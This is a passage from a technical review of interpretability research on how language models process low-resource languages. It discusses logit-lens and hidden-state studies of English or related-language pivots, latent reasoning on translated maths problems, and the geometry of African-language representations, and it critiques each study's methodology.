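Bafna and colleagues identified the language of every correct word decoded up to the fourth layer from the end, where the models tend to begin switching to the target language. English was the most common, but it accounted for only 30.7% of the correct words in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama-3.1. Most of the others were in high-resource languages, and the rest were spread across many smaller ones. The 15 most common languages made up 85% of the total in Aya-23 and 97% in Llama-3.1.

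Some layers decoded to words in unexpected languages. When the task was to translate the Spanish *lento*, "slow", into Uzbek, the third layer from the end decoded to *chậm*, the Vietnamese word for slow. When the task was to translate *piso*, "floor", into Uzbek, an earlier layer decoded to a Persian word. Wendler and colleagues would have missed such words because they tracked only English and the languages in the prompt. The mixture of languages was similar for different target languages, which is consistent with the idea that the first stage depends little on the language of the answer.

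These percentages combine all three source languages, and Telugu did not contribute equally. It supplied only about one in seven of the words for which Aya-23 found a correct concept (25.3 of 186.0 across the three languages), so the 30.7% for English mostly describes Spanish and Hindi input. In Llama-3.1, Telugu's share was around 30%, which makes that model's figure of 48.5% a better guide to Telugu input. But Bafna and colleagues broke the mixture down only by target language, so their results don't show whether English was more or less common for Telugu input than for Spanish.

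### Low-resource languages as the target

The results are very different when the model has to write the low-resource language. With Spanish or Hindi input, intermediate accuracy remained high for targets such as Nepali and Cebuano, but the model then failed to produce the right word in the target language. In the readings for Marathi, correct words in other languages disappeared over the last layers and no correct Marathi words replaced them. Aya-23 thus fails later on Nepali output than on Telugu input, where it fails before it has found a concept.

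The spread of the results also supports this division. For Hindi input to Llama-3.1, the standard deviation across target languages was 23.8 percentage points for final accuracy and 7.8 for intermediate accuracy, so the target language affected the final word much more than the concept.

The average TLP for each source language was as follows.

| Input language | Aya-23 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
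| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

The highest values for individual pairs were 82.3% for Spanish to Catalan in Aya-23 and 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1.

Across all 108 source-target pairs, the second stage caused more than half of the failures in 65% of pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. For Aya-23, that 65% consists of the 70 pairs without Telugu as the source or English as the target. English is a special case because the model needs little or no translation stage to produce it. The Aya-23 figure depends heavily on the choice of source languages, and would have been lower if the test had included more languages that the model understands as poorly as Telugu.

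They also repeated the test on four language pairs with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It found the concept about as often as the 8B model but wrote the correct target word more often. TLP fell but remained high. In this small sample, the larger size helped mainly with the second stage.

### How the design affects the numbers

The layers before the last have many more chances to match an accepted word than the final output does. A match at any of these layers counts, and it can be with any accepted word in any of the 36 languages. Adding up the average lengths of the researchers' word lists gives about 209 such words per concept. The final output is a single layer and has to match the list for a single language, which for Cebuano averages 1.3 words. This difference raises intermediate accuracy, and with it TLP.

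It could also exaggerate the gap between Spanish and Telugu input, because some languages spell words alike. The researchers do not count matches in the source language, but if a layer merely copies the Spanish input *animal*, the result matches the English and French lists and counts as a correct concept. Hindi has a smaller advantage, since it shares a script and many words with Marathi and Nepali. Telugu shares its script with none of the other 35 languages, so a copied Telugu word never counts. Llama-3.1 gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, since it could benefit from copying too. Its results for Hindi and Telugu were only about 6 points apart, compared with 51 points in Aya-23, so copying is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the drop.

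The word lists also differ in length from one language to another.

| Language | Listed words per concept |
|---|---|
| Russian | 12.9 |
| German | 9.8 |
| English | 7.5 |
| Swahili | 1.7 |
| Yoruba | 1.4 |
| Nepali | 1.1 |
| Telugu, Amharic, Chinese | 1 |

A correct Nepali synonym that isn't on the list counts as wrong, and if an earlier layer had matched one of the many German words, the failure counts as translation loss. Short lists therefore make the translation barrier look worse for most low-resource targets. They may also help explain why Catalan, whose list averages only 1.4 words, had such a high TLP with Spanish input despite being closely related to Spanish. The researchers had people check the Polish and Turkish lists, with good results, but those lists are among the longer ones.

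The lengths also bias the mixture of intermediate languages toward Russian and away from Chinese. These biases have little effect on the contrast between Spanish and Telugu input, because the lists for the intermediate languages are almost the same for every prompt language.

English instructions probably raise the English share whatever the source language, a problem that the French-to-Chinese prompts for Llama-2 avoided. Bafna and colleagues chose English because earlier research had found that models perform better with it, and they acknowledge that other prompt languages might give different results. One advantage of English in the Telugu test is that both models could be expected to understand the instruction, so a failure is more likely to come from the Telugu word itself.

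The wording of the prompt could also affect the results. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand and produce words, uses different prompts for Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of its comprehension tasks. Bafna and colleagues tried several prompts, saw small differences, and chose one that worked well for both models. Aya-23 handled Spanish and Hindi with the same prompt, so the wording is unlikely to explain its trouble with Telugu.

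Feeding the final layer's tokens back into the input has the opposite effect, lowering intermediate accuracy and TLP, because it can break up correct intermediate words. In one example, the input was Hindi, the target language was Turkish and the concept was "animal". The fifth layer from the end decoded to the Korean word for animal followed by *lar*, a Turkish plural ending. The Korean word is a clear sign that the model had found the concept, but a strict comparison with the Korean list would reject the whole string.

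This problem could make Aya-23's understanding of Telugu look somewhat worse than it is. If the final layer's first token is wrong, every earlier layer has to continue from that error, even if one of them had started on a correct word. But the problem doesn't affect single-token words, and with so many languages on the list, many concepts probably have a single-token word in at least one of them. The decoding method alone is therefore unlikely to have lowered a result like Llama-3.1's 69.4% to 25.3%.

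It may, however, explain part of another finding. In Aya-23, intermediate accuracy for Spanish input was 32.9 points lower when the target was Amharic than when it was English. Bafna and colleagues infer that the target language affects how well the model finds the concept, so the two stages are not fully separate. But the tokens fed back into the input help to complete an English word when the target is English and interrupt it when the target is Amharic, so some of the gap could come from the decoding rather than the model.

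## Low-resource questions and problems as input

Aya-23 found the right concept for only about a quarter of the Telugu words it had to translate. It could do better or worse on whole sentences. A name, a number or a familiar phrase can make up for a word the model doesn't know, and a Telugu question can be answered in Telugu, so the model doesn't have to link it to another language. But the model also has to recall a fact or do a calculation.

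When a question or problem is in a low-resource language, the answer may appear at a later layer than it does for English, or it may not appear at any layer until the model has written several sentences of working. Both delays are compatible with a stage that all languages share. If Swahili problems took a separate path, the middle layers would represent them in a form specific to Swahili, even when the model solves them.

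### Questions in supported languages

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to factual questions such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". Their dataset has 2,619 facts in 17 languages. At every layer, they measured how highly the correct answer in the question's language and its English translation ranked among all tokens in the vocabulary.

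In Llama-2-7B, averaged over 12 languages, the English answer and the answer in the question's language both ranked far down until about layer 12, then rose together. From layer 28, the English answer fell while the other kept rising. BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model with 31.3% English in its training data, showed the same pattern in 7 languages, with both answers rising together between layers 15 and 19. The temporary rise of the English answer supports an English-like stage for questions as well as for single words.

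They also compared the hidden states at the end of the prompt across languages. For the same question in English and another language, cosine similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers. Some of this similarity could come from the wording, since every prompt ends in "The answer is:" or its translation, so they paired questions that did not match as a control. In Llama-2, similarity fell from about layer 9 for questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, and from about layer 12 for questions about the capitals of two different countries. Matching questions stayed similar until layer 28. The middle layers thus seem to represent the kind of fact first and then the particular answer, in a form that the tested languages share.

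None of those languages is African or Indian. The dataset includes Hebrew and Arabic, which are low-resource for Llama-2, but Wang and colleagues tested each model only on languages that it covers. Among the languages Llama-2 covers, the overlap between the facts it got right in English and in the other language was 83% for Hungarian and 62% for Chinese, although Hungarian has a smaller share of the training data. Wang and colleagues point to script as a major factor.

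In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) examined individual questions instead of averages. One of their three tests was Belebele, a set of 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, available in 122 languages. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.3% of them correctly in English, 70.6% in Spanish, and 55.4% in both Hindi and Thai. The researchers took the questions it got right in English and compared those it also got right in another language with those it got wrong in that language.

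For each question, they checked whether the hidden states matched across languages. For example, a short story with two possible endings, written in English and Hindi, counts as aligned at a given layer if each Hindi version is closer to its English translation than to the English version with the other ending. A stricter test also requires the translations to be closer to each other than the two versions in the same language are. At layer 14, 92.9% of the Hindi stories passed the first test and 64.9% the second. The stricter test is hard to pass because two versions in the same language share most of their text.

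Alignment was higher for the questions that Llama-3.1 got right in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons. Each comparison covered one language, one set of questions and one measure of alignment. Eight of these differences were statistically significant. Hindi and Thai were less aligned with English than Spanish and German were. This is evidence of a weaker link to a shared stage, but only from languages that the model's developers support. Alignment here means similarity to English hidden states, which can exist even if the lens does not decode those states as English words. Ravisankar and colleagues also copied English hidden states into failed runs, which a later section covers.

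### Mathematics problems with the working cut short

Swahili and Telugu do appear in a study of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of that working a model needs. If a model can give the right answer before the answer appears in its text, it must have either worked out the rest in its hidden states, which the paper calls latent reasoning, or memorized the problem.

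Liu and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained further on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The main test was MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems that people had translated from English into ten languages. They class English, Spanish, German, French, Russian and Chinese as high-resource, Bengali, Japanese and Thai as mid-resource, and Swahili and Telugu as low-resource. They based these groups on the general availability of training text and how well current models cover each language, because they had no figures for these particular models.

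A short opening phrase in the problem's language kept each model working in that language. The researchers then cut the working off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its sentences and made the model answer at once. Averaging accuracy over all the cut-off points gives one score. A second score counts only the correct answers that the model gave before the answer had appeared in its working:

latent reasoning score = average over all cut-off points of a(r) × (1 − g(r))

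where a(r) is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction r of its working, and g(r) is the share of the correctly solved problems whose answer is already in the visible text. In the table, the latent reasoning score is in brackets after the average accuracy.

| Model size | English | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.52 (0.38) | 0.10 (0.08) | 0.24 (0.15) |
| 14B | 0.59 (0.44) | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.20) |
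| 32B | 0.75 (0.53) | 0.38 (0.30) | 0.39 (0.30) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is much weaker in low-resource languages and that models rely more on written reasoning there. The first conclusion is clear from the scores, but the second is less clear because both scores also fall when a model solves fewer problems. For example, a model that solves 40% of problems immediately and one that solves 80%, but only in the second half of its written reasoning, both average about 0.4.

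Dividing the second score by the first removes some of this ambiguity. In the 32B model, 71% of the English score came from answers that were not yet in the text, compared with 79% for Swahili and 77% for Telugu. So when the model solved a Swahili problem from partial working, it relied no more on having already written the answer than it did in English. Accuracy generally rises earlier and more steadily for high-resource languages, so some low-resource answers come later in the working. But a large part of the gap is probably due to problems the model doesn't solve at all.

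The gap also appears in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which lacks the DeepSeek versions' additional training in reasoning. It averaged 0.70 in English, 0.41 in Swahili and 0.49 in Telugu. On 60 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, the 32B DeepSeek version averaged 0.18 in English and 0.01 in both Swahili and Telugu. This leaves almost no correct answers in those two languages for a study of timing.

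### The layer at which the answer appears

The model runs through all its layers again for each new sentence of working, so an answer that needs more working doesn't necessarily appear at a later layer. Liu and colleagues checked the layers directly by using the logit lens to rank the first token of the correct answer at each one. Within each model, the curves of rank by layer were nearly the same for all eleven languages, on both easy and hard problems. The curves differed much more between model sizes than between languages.

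On this measure, Swahili and Telugu answers emerge at about the same depth as English ones, which is consistent with a shared mechanism. But the answers are numbers, written with the same digits in every language, so the lens cannot show whether the model processed the problems through English.

The similar curves may not even show that the model solves the problems in the same layers. The Qwen tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the first token of 48 is 4. Because the researchers prompt the model for a number, all ten digits probably rise in the ranking at around the same layer, including when the model is about to give a wrong answer. This could explain why the curves are so similar although accuracy differs so much. Comparing the correct digit with the other nine would distinguish progress on the problem from preparation to write a number.

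Liu and colleagues base their case for an "English-centered" pathway mainly on the similarity of hidden states. At each cut-off point, they compared the state at the end of the visible working with the corresponding state in English. High-resource languages, including Chinese and Russian, which do not use the Latin alphabet, were closer to English than Japanese or Telugu were. They then separated the problems that the model solved in at least one of ten attempts from those it never solved. German was about equally close to English in both groups, while Thai was closer on solved problems. Swahili was further from English in both groups and relatively closer to the other languages.

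They read the Swahili result as a sign of "a more autonomous subspace", meaning a set of directions in the hidden state that the model uses largely for that language. Of their results, this one most favours a separate path, especially since the distance remains when the model solves the problem. But Swahili is also relatively close to languages other than English, which is hard to reconcile with a path used only for Swahili. The next section covers geometric probes of African languages, which give more direct evidence on this question.

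The comparison also assumes that two pieces of working cut at the same percentage have reached the same stage of the solution. In the 14B model, the median length was 18 sentences for Swahili and 10 for English. Three sentences into the English text, the model may be multiplying the price by the number of items, while five sentences into the Swahili text it may still be restating the problem. The hidden states would then differ even if the model used the same directions for both languages. Raw cosine similarity is also hard to interpret because hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts can look similar. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore compared matching pairs with mismatched ones.

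### Checking for memorized problems

MGSM is public, so a model that answers a problem without writing out any steps may have been trained on that problem. Liu and colleagues took the problems that each model had solved this way and changed one number in each, so that the answer should change. If the model still gave the old answer, it had probably memorized it. They also reworded the problems without changing the numbers. A model that really solves the problems should still answer the reworded versions correctly.

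| Result without working | English | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer after a changed number, 7B | 31% | 52% | 40% |
| Old answer after a changed number, 32B | 32% | 37% | 33% |
| Correct after rewording, 7B | 70% | 45% | 58% |
| Correct after rewording, 32B | 81% | 83% | 76% |

The first two rows overstate memorization because about 10% of the changed problems had the same answer as the original. The models also had ten attempts at each problem, so some matches with the original answer may be lucky guesses.

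The 32B model did about as well in Swahili as in English on these checks, so memorization does not explain its success on Swahili problems. The evidence against memorization is much weaker for the 7B model. In Swahili, it repeated the old answer for about half the changed problems and failed on more than half the reworded ones. Letting it write new working lowered its accuracy on the reworded problems to 35%. It had solved few Swahili problems originally, so these percentages probably come from a small sample. Memorization would not rule out a shared stage, because a model that learned a problem in English and recognized it in Swahili would still have connected the two languages.

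### Multiple-choice answers and model size

Lim and colleagues make the most explicit case for language-specific processing. They used Belebele in all 122 languages, mMMLU (general-knowledge questions) in 15, and mHellaSwag (questions that ask for the most sensible continuation of a text) in 10. At every fourth layer, they used their length-adjusted scores to compare the question's language with English.

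| Model | Layers | Language ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | English in the middle layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | English in the middle layers |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | question's language from layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | English in the middle layers |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | question's language from layer 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | question's language from layer 40 |

They conclude that small models work mainly in a shared space close to English, while larger ones move into the subspaces of individual languages. Within each family, the smallest model favours English and the largest does not. But size cannot be the only factor. Qwen 7B switches to the question's language a seventh of the way through its layers, while Qwen 32B switches 63% of the way through. Gemma 9B is also larger than Qwen 7B, yet it favours English in its middle layers. Differences in training may matter as much, since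 Qwen's developers tuned it on instructions in many languages.

The prompt also gives the question's language an advantage, because it lists the answer choices in that language without English translations. A model can therefore give a Swahili choice a high probability by copying it from the prompt, much as Llama-2 did with Chinese and Estonian words in the repetition task. If larger models copy long phrases more readily, copying would produce the same results without any separate reasoning in Swahili. The model's task was also to output a letter from A to D, so the method measures the probability of phrases that the model was not about to write.

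Lim and colleagues also found that languages whose own answer choices scored higher relative to English tended to benefit less from the model's abilities in other languages. They measured this benefit as the share of questions the model answered correctly in another language that it also answered correctly in the language being tested. On Belebele, the correlation was −0.5 for Qwen 3B and 0.0 for Qwen 32B. On mHellaSwag, it was −0.9 or stronger in all three Qwen models, but that result covers only ten languages.

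They take this as evidence that separate processing blocks the transfer of knowledge. However, the length adjustment could produce the same correlation, because the languages it favours are often low-resource ones, in which models know less. A language could then have both a high score for its own answer choices and poor transfer, even if the model had no separate subspace for it.

### Yoruba and steering towards English

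The results in the table average over all languages, so they do not show whether low-resource input behaves differently. Lim and colleagues plotted individual languages' hidden states for 50 matching Belebele questions. They used principal component analysis, which reduces thousands of numbers to the few directions in which the states vary most. In Gemma 2 9B, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38. Yoruba was among the last to move towards the others and remained apart throughout. In the 27B model, languages overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then formed tighter clusters of their own.

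Yoruba stands apart even in a model where most languages share a space. This supports separate representation more directly than the scores of the answer choices do, but it does not show that the model reaches correct answers by a separate path. When asked mMMLU questions in Yoruba, even the larger models mostly failed to retrieve knowledge that they had in other languages, so the Yoruba cluster may consist of text that the model failed to interpret. Plotting only the questions that the model answers correctly in Yoruba would be a better test. A plot of a few directions can also miss meaning that the languages share in other directions.

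A steering experiment gives some reason to think that inputs in at least some weak languages can reach the shared stage. Lim and colleagues averaged the difference between the hidden states for English prompts and for the same prompts in another language, then added this average to the hidden state at the end of new prompts in that language. In Gemma 2 2B, this improved accuracy and made the model's answers match its English answers more often. On Belebele, the languages that gained most were written in the Latin alphabet and had started with low accuracy. Larger models benefited less.

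The added vector was the same for every question in a given language and test, so it could not contain the answer to any of them. The information needed for the additional correct answers must already have been in the model's processing of the prompt. This suggests that these languages have a weak connection to the English-like stage more than no connection. But the vector might also have corrected something unrelated to meaning, such as a tendency to choose the letter A whenever the prompt is not in English.

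## Intermediate languages other than English

More than half of the correct intermediate words that Bafna and colleagues decoded were not English. For low-resource input, the obvious candidate for another intermediate language is a larger related one. A model trained on little Marathi might process it through Hindi, as Llama-2 seems to process French through English.

Bayazit and colleagues count a pivot at every layer where the most probable latent language differs from the language of the prompt. On this measure, their results depended fairly little on the topic of the text or on the probe's set of candidate languages. However, the pattern across layers could differ a great deal between models, so differences in training are a plausible explanation.

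### What could make a language the pivot

A language's share of the training text may affect whether a model uses it as an intermediate language. If this were the only factor, a model should use the same intermediate language for every input. A model trained mostly on English would use English for both Marathi and Yoruba, and one trained mostly on Japanese would use Japanese for both.

Another is closeness to the language being processed. The pivot would then change with the prompt, to Hindi for Marathi or Indonesian for Javanese. Script could also matter on its own, since languages that share a script can share tokens. (The middle layers may also contain Latin-letter spellings of words from other scripts, which the next section covers.)

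Hindi is related to Marathi, uses the same script and has far more text online, so the two are a poor pair for separating the effects of these factors. Urdu and Hindi would be more useful because they are very closely related but have different scripts. Most of the evidence on intermediate languages other than English comes from Chinese and Japanese, which are unrelated, although Japanese uses Chinese characters and has borrowed many Chinese words.

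### Models trained on Japanese

Zhong and colleagues compared three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. One of them, Swallow, is a version of Llama-2 trained further, mostly on Japanese.

| Model | English | Japanese | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 2,000 billion |
| Swallow (further training only) | 10% | 90% | 100 billion |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 300 billion |

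One study tested Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp on 166 words and short phrases, using translation, repetition and cloze prompts modelled on the Llama-2 experiments. When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English and Swallow's to a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers decoded mainly to Japanese, with almost no English in the repetition and cloze tasks.

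Counting Llama-2's original training, Swallow's training text was still about 86% English and 4% Japanese. Japanese can therefore appear in the middle layers without making up most of the training text, at least if it comes last in training. However, the larger vocabularies of Swallow and LLM-jp may account for part of the difference from Llama-2.

The researchers then used prompts in French and Chinese, with no English or Japanese. Their figures for LLM-jp's training data leave no share for French or Chinese. The model must have learned some of both from stray text, but they are low-resource languages for it, even if they are common in other training data. LLM-jp's middle layers gave Japanese words a much higher probability than English ones when the answer was in Chinese, but gave English words the higher probability when the answer was in French.

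This reversal is the best evidence in the study that closeness between languages matters. LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, so the amount of training text can't explain it. Vocabulary size can't explain it either, because the same English and Japanese words were scored in both cases. But French and English share many spellings, and Chinese and Japanese share characters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on related meanings or similar strings.

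Swallow used both English and Japanese in these tests and generally favoured English. Unexpectedly, Japanese scored higher when Swallow translated from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese. Zhong and colleagues suggested that the training data might contain French–Chinese word pairs, but could not check this.

*What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, varied the source and target languages separately. A target closer to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese words in the later middle layers, and a source closer to Japanese raised it in the earlier ones. This suggests a simpler explanation for Swallow's odd result, which is that the Chinese source text may have raised the probability of Japanese words.

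In LLM-jp-3, a newer model with a similar balance of languages, the decoded language could shift from one close to the source to one close to the target before reaching the target itself. The researchers call this a "probabilistic cascade". When the source was the French word *préparation* and the target was the Chinese word 准备, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to the English fragment "prepar" and LLM-jp-3's to 準備, the Japanese word for preparation. But 準備 is also the Chinese word in traditional characters, as used in Taiwan. It is more likely to be Japanese here because LLM-jp-3 was trained on so much Japanese, but the string alone doesn't show which language it is.

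The follow-up also tested eight specialized models on cloze tasks, two each for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. In each pair, one model started as a mostly English model and was then trained further in its target language, while the other was trained on a mixture of languages from the start. English made up at most 25% of the further training, yet most of the further-trained models still decoded mainly to English. The models with mixed training decoded mainly to their own language from early layers, though the French model Lucie sometimes favoured English words, probably because French and English spell many words alike. Jais decoded mainly to Arabic even though it was trained on twice as much English, so a language can dominate decoding on its own cloze tasks without being the largest in the training data.

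Along with English words, Llama-2's middle layers seem to produce facts typical of English text. Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. LLM-jp's middle layers did not favour September. The follow-up found similar differences in 49 questions about "our country", such as its official language or highest mountain. This is some evidence that the English words are more than labels on neutral concepts. But a model trained on little Japanese text will also have learned less about Japan, whatever language its middle layers decode to.

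### Japanese words on the way to Chinese

LLM-jp has only two strong languages that could serve as an intermediate language, while Aya-23-8B has many more. Trinley and colleagues ran 54 word-translation tasks in 13 languages on Aya-23, Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Chinese. They used the synonym sums and the 0.1 threshold described earlier.

When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, layers 20 to 27 decoded to several languages, including Japanese, but English remained the strongest. Llama-3.1 decoded mostly to English until its final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, most layers decoded mainly to Chinese, even though the input was English.

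Trinley and colleagues interpret the Japanese words in Aya-23 as activation of a "typologically related" language, meaning one with a similar structure. But Japanese grammar is very different from Chinese, so script and borrowed vocabulary are a better explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that some overlap between the Chinese and Japanese tokens probably remained in their data, which means some of the apparent Japanese could be Chinese appearing early.

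The paper's statistics give only limited support to the idea of several pivot languages. They compare each language's total probability across layers in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1. The paper reports significant differences for eight of the 13 languages but names seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. The totals cover all 54 tasks, including those in which the language was the source or the target. Llama-3.1 does not officially support Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, so Aya-23 may have given them more probability because it writes them better. A test of whether a language is a pivot would have to exclude every task that uses that language.

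An analysis of neurons, the individual units inside a layer, did not distinguish the effect of relatedness from that of script either. Trinley and colleagues mixed French or Chinese sentences with words from other languages and counted the neurons that different mixtures shared. French-based mixtures overlapped slightly more than Chinese-based ones on one measure, but Chinese-based mixtures shared far more neurons on another, 332 on average against 138. The researchers found no clear pattern by language family or script.

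Across the three models, the output language affected the readings more than the input language did, making a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages compared with seven. This matters for low-resource input because a related language might appear mainly when the model has to write a neighbouring one. The 13 languages include Finnish and Estonian, which are related and share a script, but Aya-23 officially supports neither, so it is a poor model for testing whether Estonian input passes through Finnish.

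### Shared layers without English

Models with less English in their training data sometimes show no English stage. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5, which was trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese, and reported no English output in the intermediate layers. They gave no measurements and did not say whether the layers instead decoded to Chinese, the language of the answer or nothing recognizable.

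For comparison, they showed that Mistral-7B, a mostly English model, did produce English words before answering in Chinese, Japanese or Russian when asked to label product reviews as positive or negative. The English stage grew stronger after they trained Mistral to translate questions from Swahili and Hindi into English, although that training included none of the three tested languages. The Qwen1.5 observation probably doesn't hold for every later Qwen model, because *LinguaMap* found a lean towards English in Qwen-3-32B, and Lim and colleagues found one in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested.

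If a model has no English stage, its languages might still share their middle layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other four languages divided the rest equally. They also trained one model without English, on equal amounts of the other four languages. All the models used tokenizers built from equal amounts of text in five languages, so that changing the share of English would not change how words were split.

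A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate part of the computation in a model's layers. It does so with a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so researchers can check which texts activate each one. Harrasse and colleagues gave every feature f a multilingual score,

H(f) = −(sum of p · log p over the five languages) ÷ log 5

where p is a language's share of the text samples that activate the feature. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. A feature that responds equally to English and French, and to nothing else, scores log 2 ÷ log 5, or about 0.43.

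In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. This was true for every mixture, including the one without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. The shared stage therefore does not depend on English. The pattern also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, but not in the four-layer models.

As English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84%. But the other languages overlapped more with one another, at about 89%. If the model connected them through English, each should have had more in common with English than with the rest.

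The results are consistent with a concept space whose position depends on the training data. Applying a logit lens to the model without English could still produce words from one language, but the transcoder results do not show which language that would be.

None of the five languages was truly low-resource. Even in the 90% English mixture, each of the other four made up 2.5% of the text, about 19 times the Chinese share in Llama-2. Arabic still gave some indication of what happens to a language that the tokenizer handles badly. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its first layers, up to layer 3, to reassemble them. The middle layers then received less usable input, even though they could represent meanings in a form shared across languages.

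### African languages in Gemma

*Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026) is a rare study of languages such as Yoruba and Wolof in a recent large model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. It compares nine African languages with Danish, Finnish and Quechua, an indigenous language of South America. The test set had 1,628 English sentences about cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half of them African and half Western. Google's Gemini 3 Pro translated every sentence into all 12 languages.

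For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states at all token positions. They then trained a simple classifier on the English averages to identify which of the four topics a sentence was about, and applied it unchanged to the other languages. The test sentences named only places, foods and languages that the classifier had not seen in training. Guessing would give 25%. These were the results at layer 19 of 60:

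| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Danish | 71% |
| Swahili | 61% |
| Finnish | 55% |
| Amharic | 54% |
| Quechua | 51% |
| Somali | 49% |
| Hausa | 44% |
| Zulu | 40% |
| Wolof, Songhai | 38% |
| Igbo | 33% |
| Yoruba | 26% |

The classifier learned which directions in the English hidden states indicate a topic. Those directions still carried much of the same information in Swahili but almost none in Yoruba. This is consistent with Lim and colleagues' plot of the older Gemma model, where Yoruba sits apart. Script cannot explain the order, since Amharic has its own script and Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet.

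Yoruba may still have something in common with English despite its score near chance, because the topic might be present in other directions. A second method, which looks for any directions in which the two languages' hidden states vary together, gave Yoruba 0.68 and Danish 0.69, both well above the scores for randomly paired sentences. Gemma may thus represent the same contrasts in Yoruba and English but arrange them differently.

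Said and Shock do not read the table as a ranking by amount of training text. They point out that the study cannot separate the effects of training data, translation quality and the way the tokenizer splits each language, and no independent speakers checked the translations. If Gemini's Yoruba translations are poor, Gemma could score badly on them even if it understands good Yoruba.

Said and Shock's other main finding is what they call a "regional semantic hub". For each language, they subtracted the average hidden state of the Western sentences from that of the African ones to get a direction that represents "about Africa rather than the West". They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely these directions matched across languages.

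| Layer | Between African languages | Between African and control languages |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.815 | 0.540 |
| 19 | 0.746 | 0.345 |
| 24 | 0.596 | 0.282 |
| 59 (last) | 0.821 | 0.742 |

"Hub" here means only that the African languages represent the contrast more similarly to one another than to Danish, Finnish or Quechua. The similarity extends across language families. At layer 19, Niger-Congo languages such as Yoruba and Swahili had an average similarity of 0.767 to Afro-Asiatic languages such as Hausa and Amharic. Family still had some effect. Yoruba and Igbo, which are related, matched each other better than they matched Hausa at 11 of the 12 layers measured, but the difference at layer 19 was only about 0.08.

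The study compares the geometry of hidden states and never decodes them into words, so "hub" is misleading if it suggests that Gemma routes Yoruba through Swahili or some common African language. Said and Shock say that the study does not test which language the model uses while predicting a token. The contrast is also about Africa itself, which writing in African languages may discuss in ways that Danish writing doesn't. Directions for a neutral contrast, such as food versus cities, might show no regional grouping.

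The effect was weaker in a second model, Aya Expanse 32B, where the African languages differed from the control at only two of 11 layers. That comparison included just five African languages and used Finnish as the only control.

### Related languages as pivots

There appears to be no published layer-by-layer test of whether models process Marathi through Hindi or Javanese through Indonesian. Such a test would need words that the two languages spell differently. "Big" would work for Marathi and Hindi because it is मोठा in Marathi and बड़ा in Hindi, but "flower" would not, because it is फूल in both. The model should answer in an unrelated language such as Tamil, and the same words in Telugu could serve as a control input. If Hindi words appeared in the middle layers more often after Marathi input than after Telugu input, and Marathi input also produced more Hindi words than English words there,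 that would be evidence that the model processes Marathi through Hindi.

The most direct evidence comes from Arabic. Models often answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, even when the prompt is in a regional dialect. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) compared the internal representations of 26 Arabic varieties in several families of models and found no evidence that the standard variety dominated in any layer. The dialects' representations overlapped heavily, much more than those of clearly distinct languages do.

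This counts against a pivot through standard Arabic but does not rule one out. The varieties overlap so much that it is hard to tell a common Arabic representation from a standard Arabic one that the model also uses for dialects. Sallouh and colleagues conclude only that a preference in the output does not reveal what dominates inside the model. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) give further reason to separate output preferences from internal representations. They pushed Arabic models towards particular dialects by adding vectors to the hidden states, without retraining. The models thus had usable information about the dialects even though they tended to write standard Arabic.

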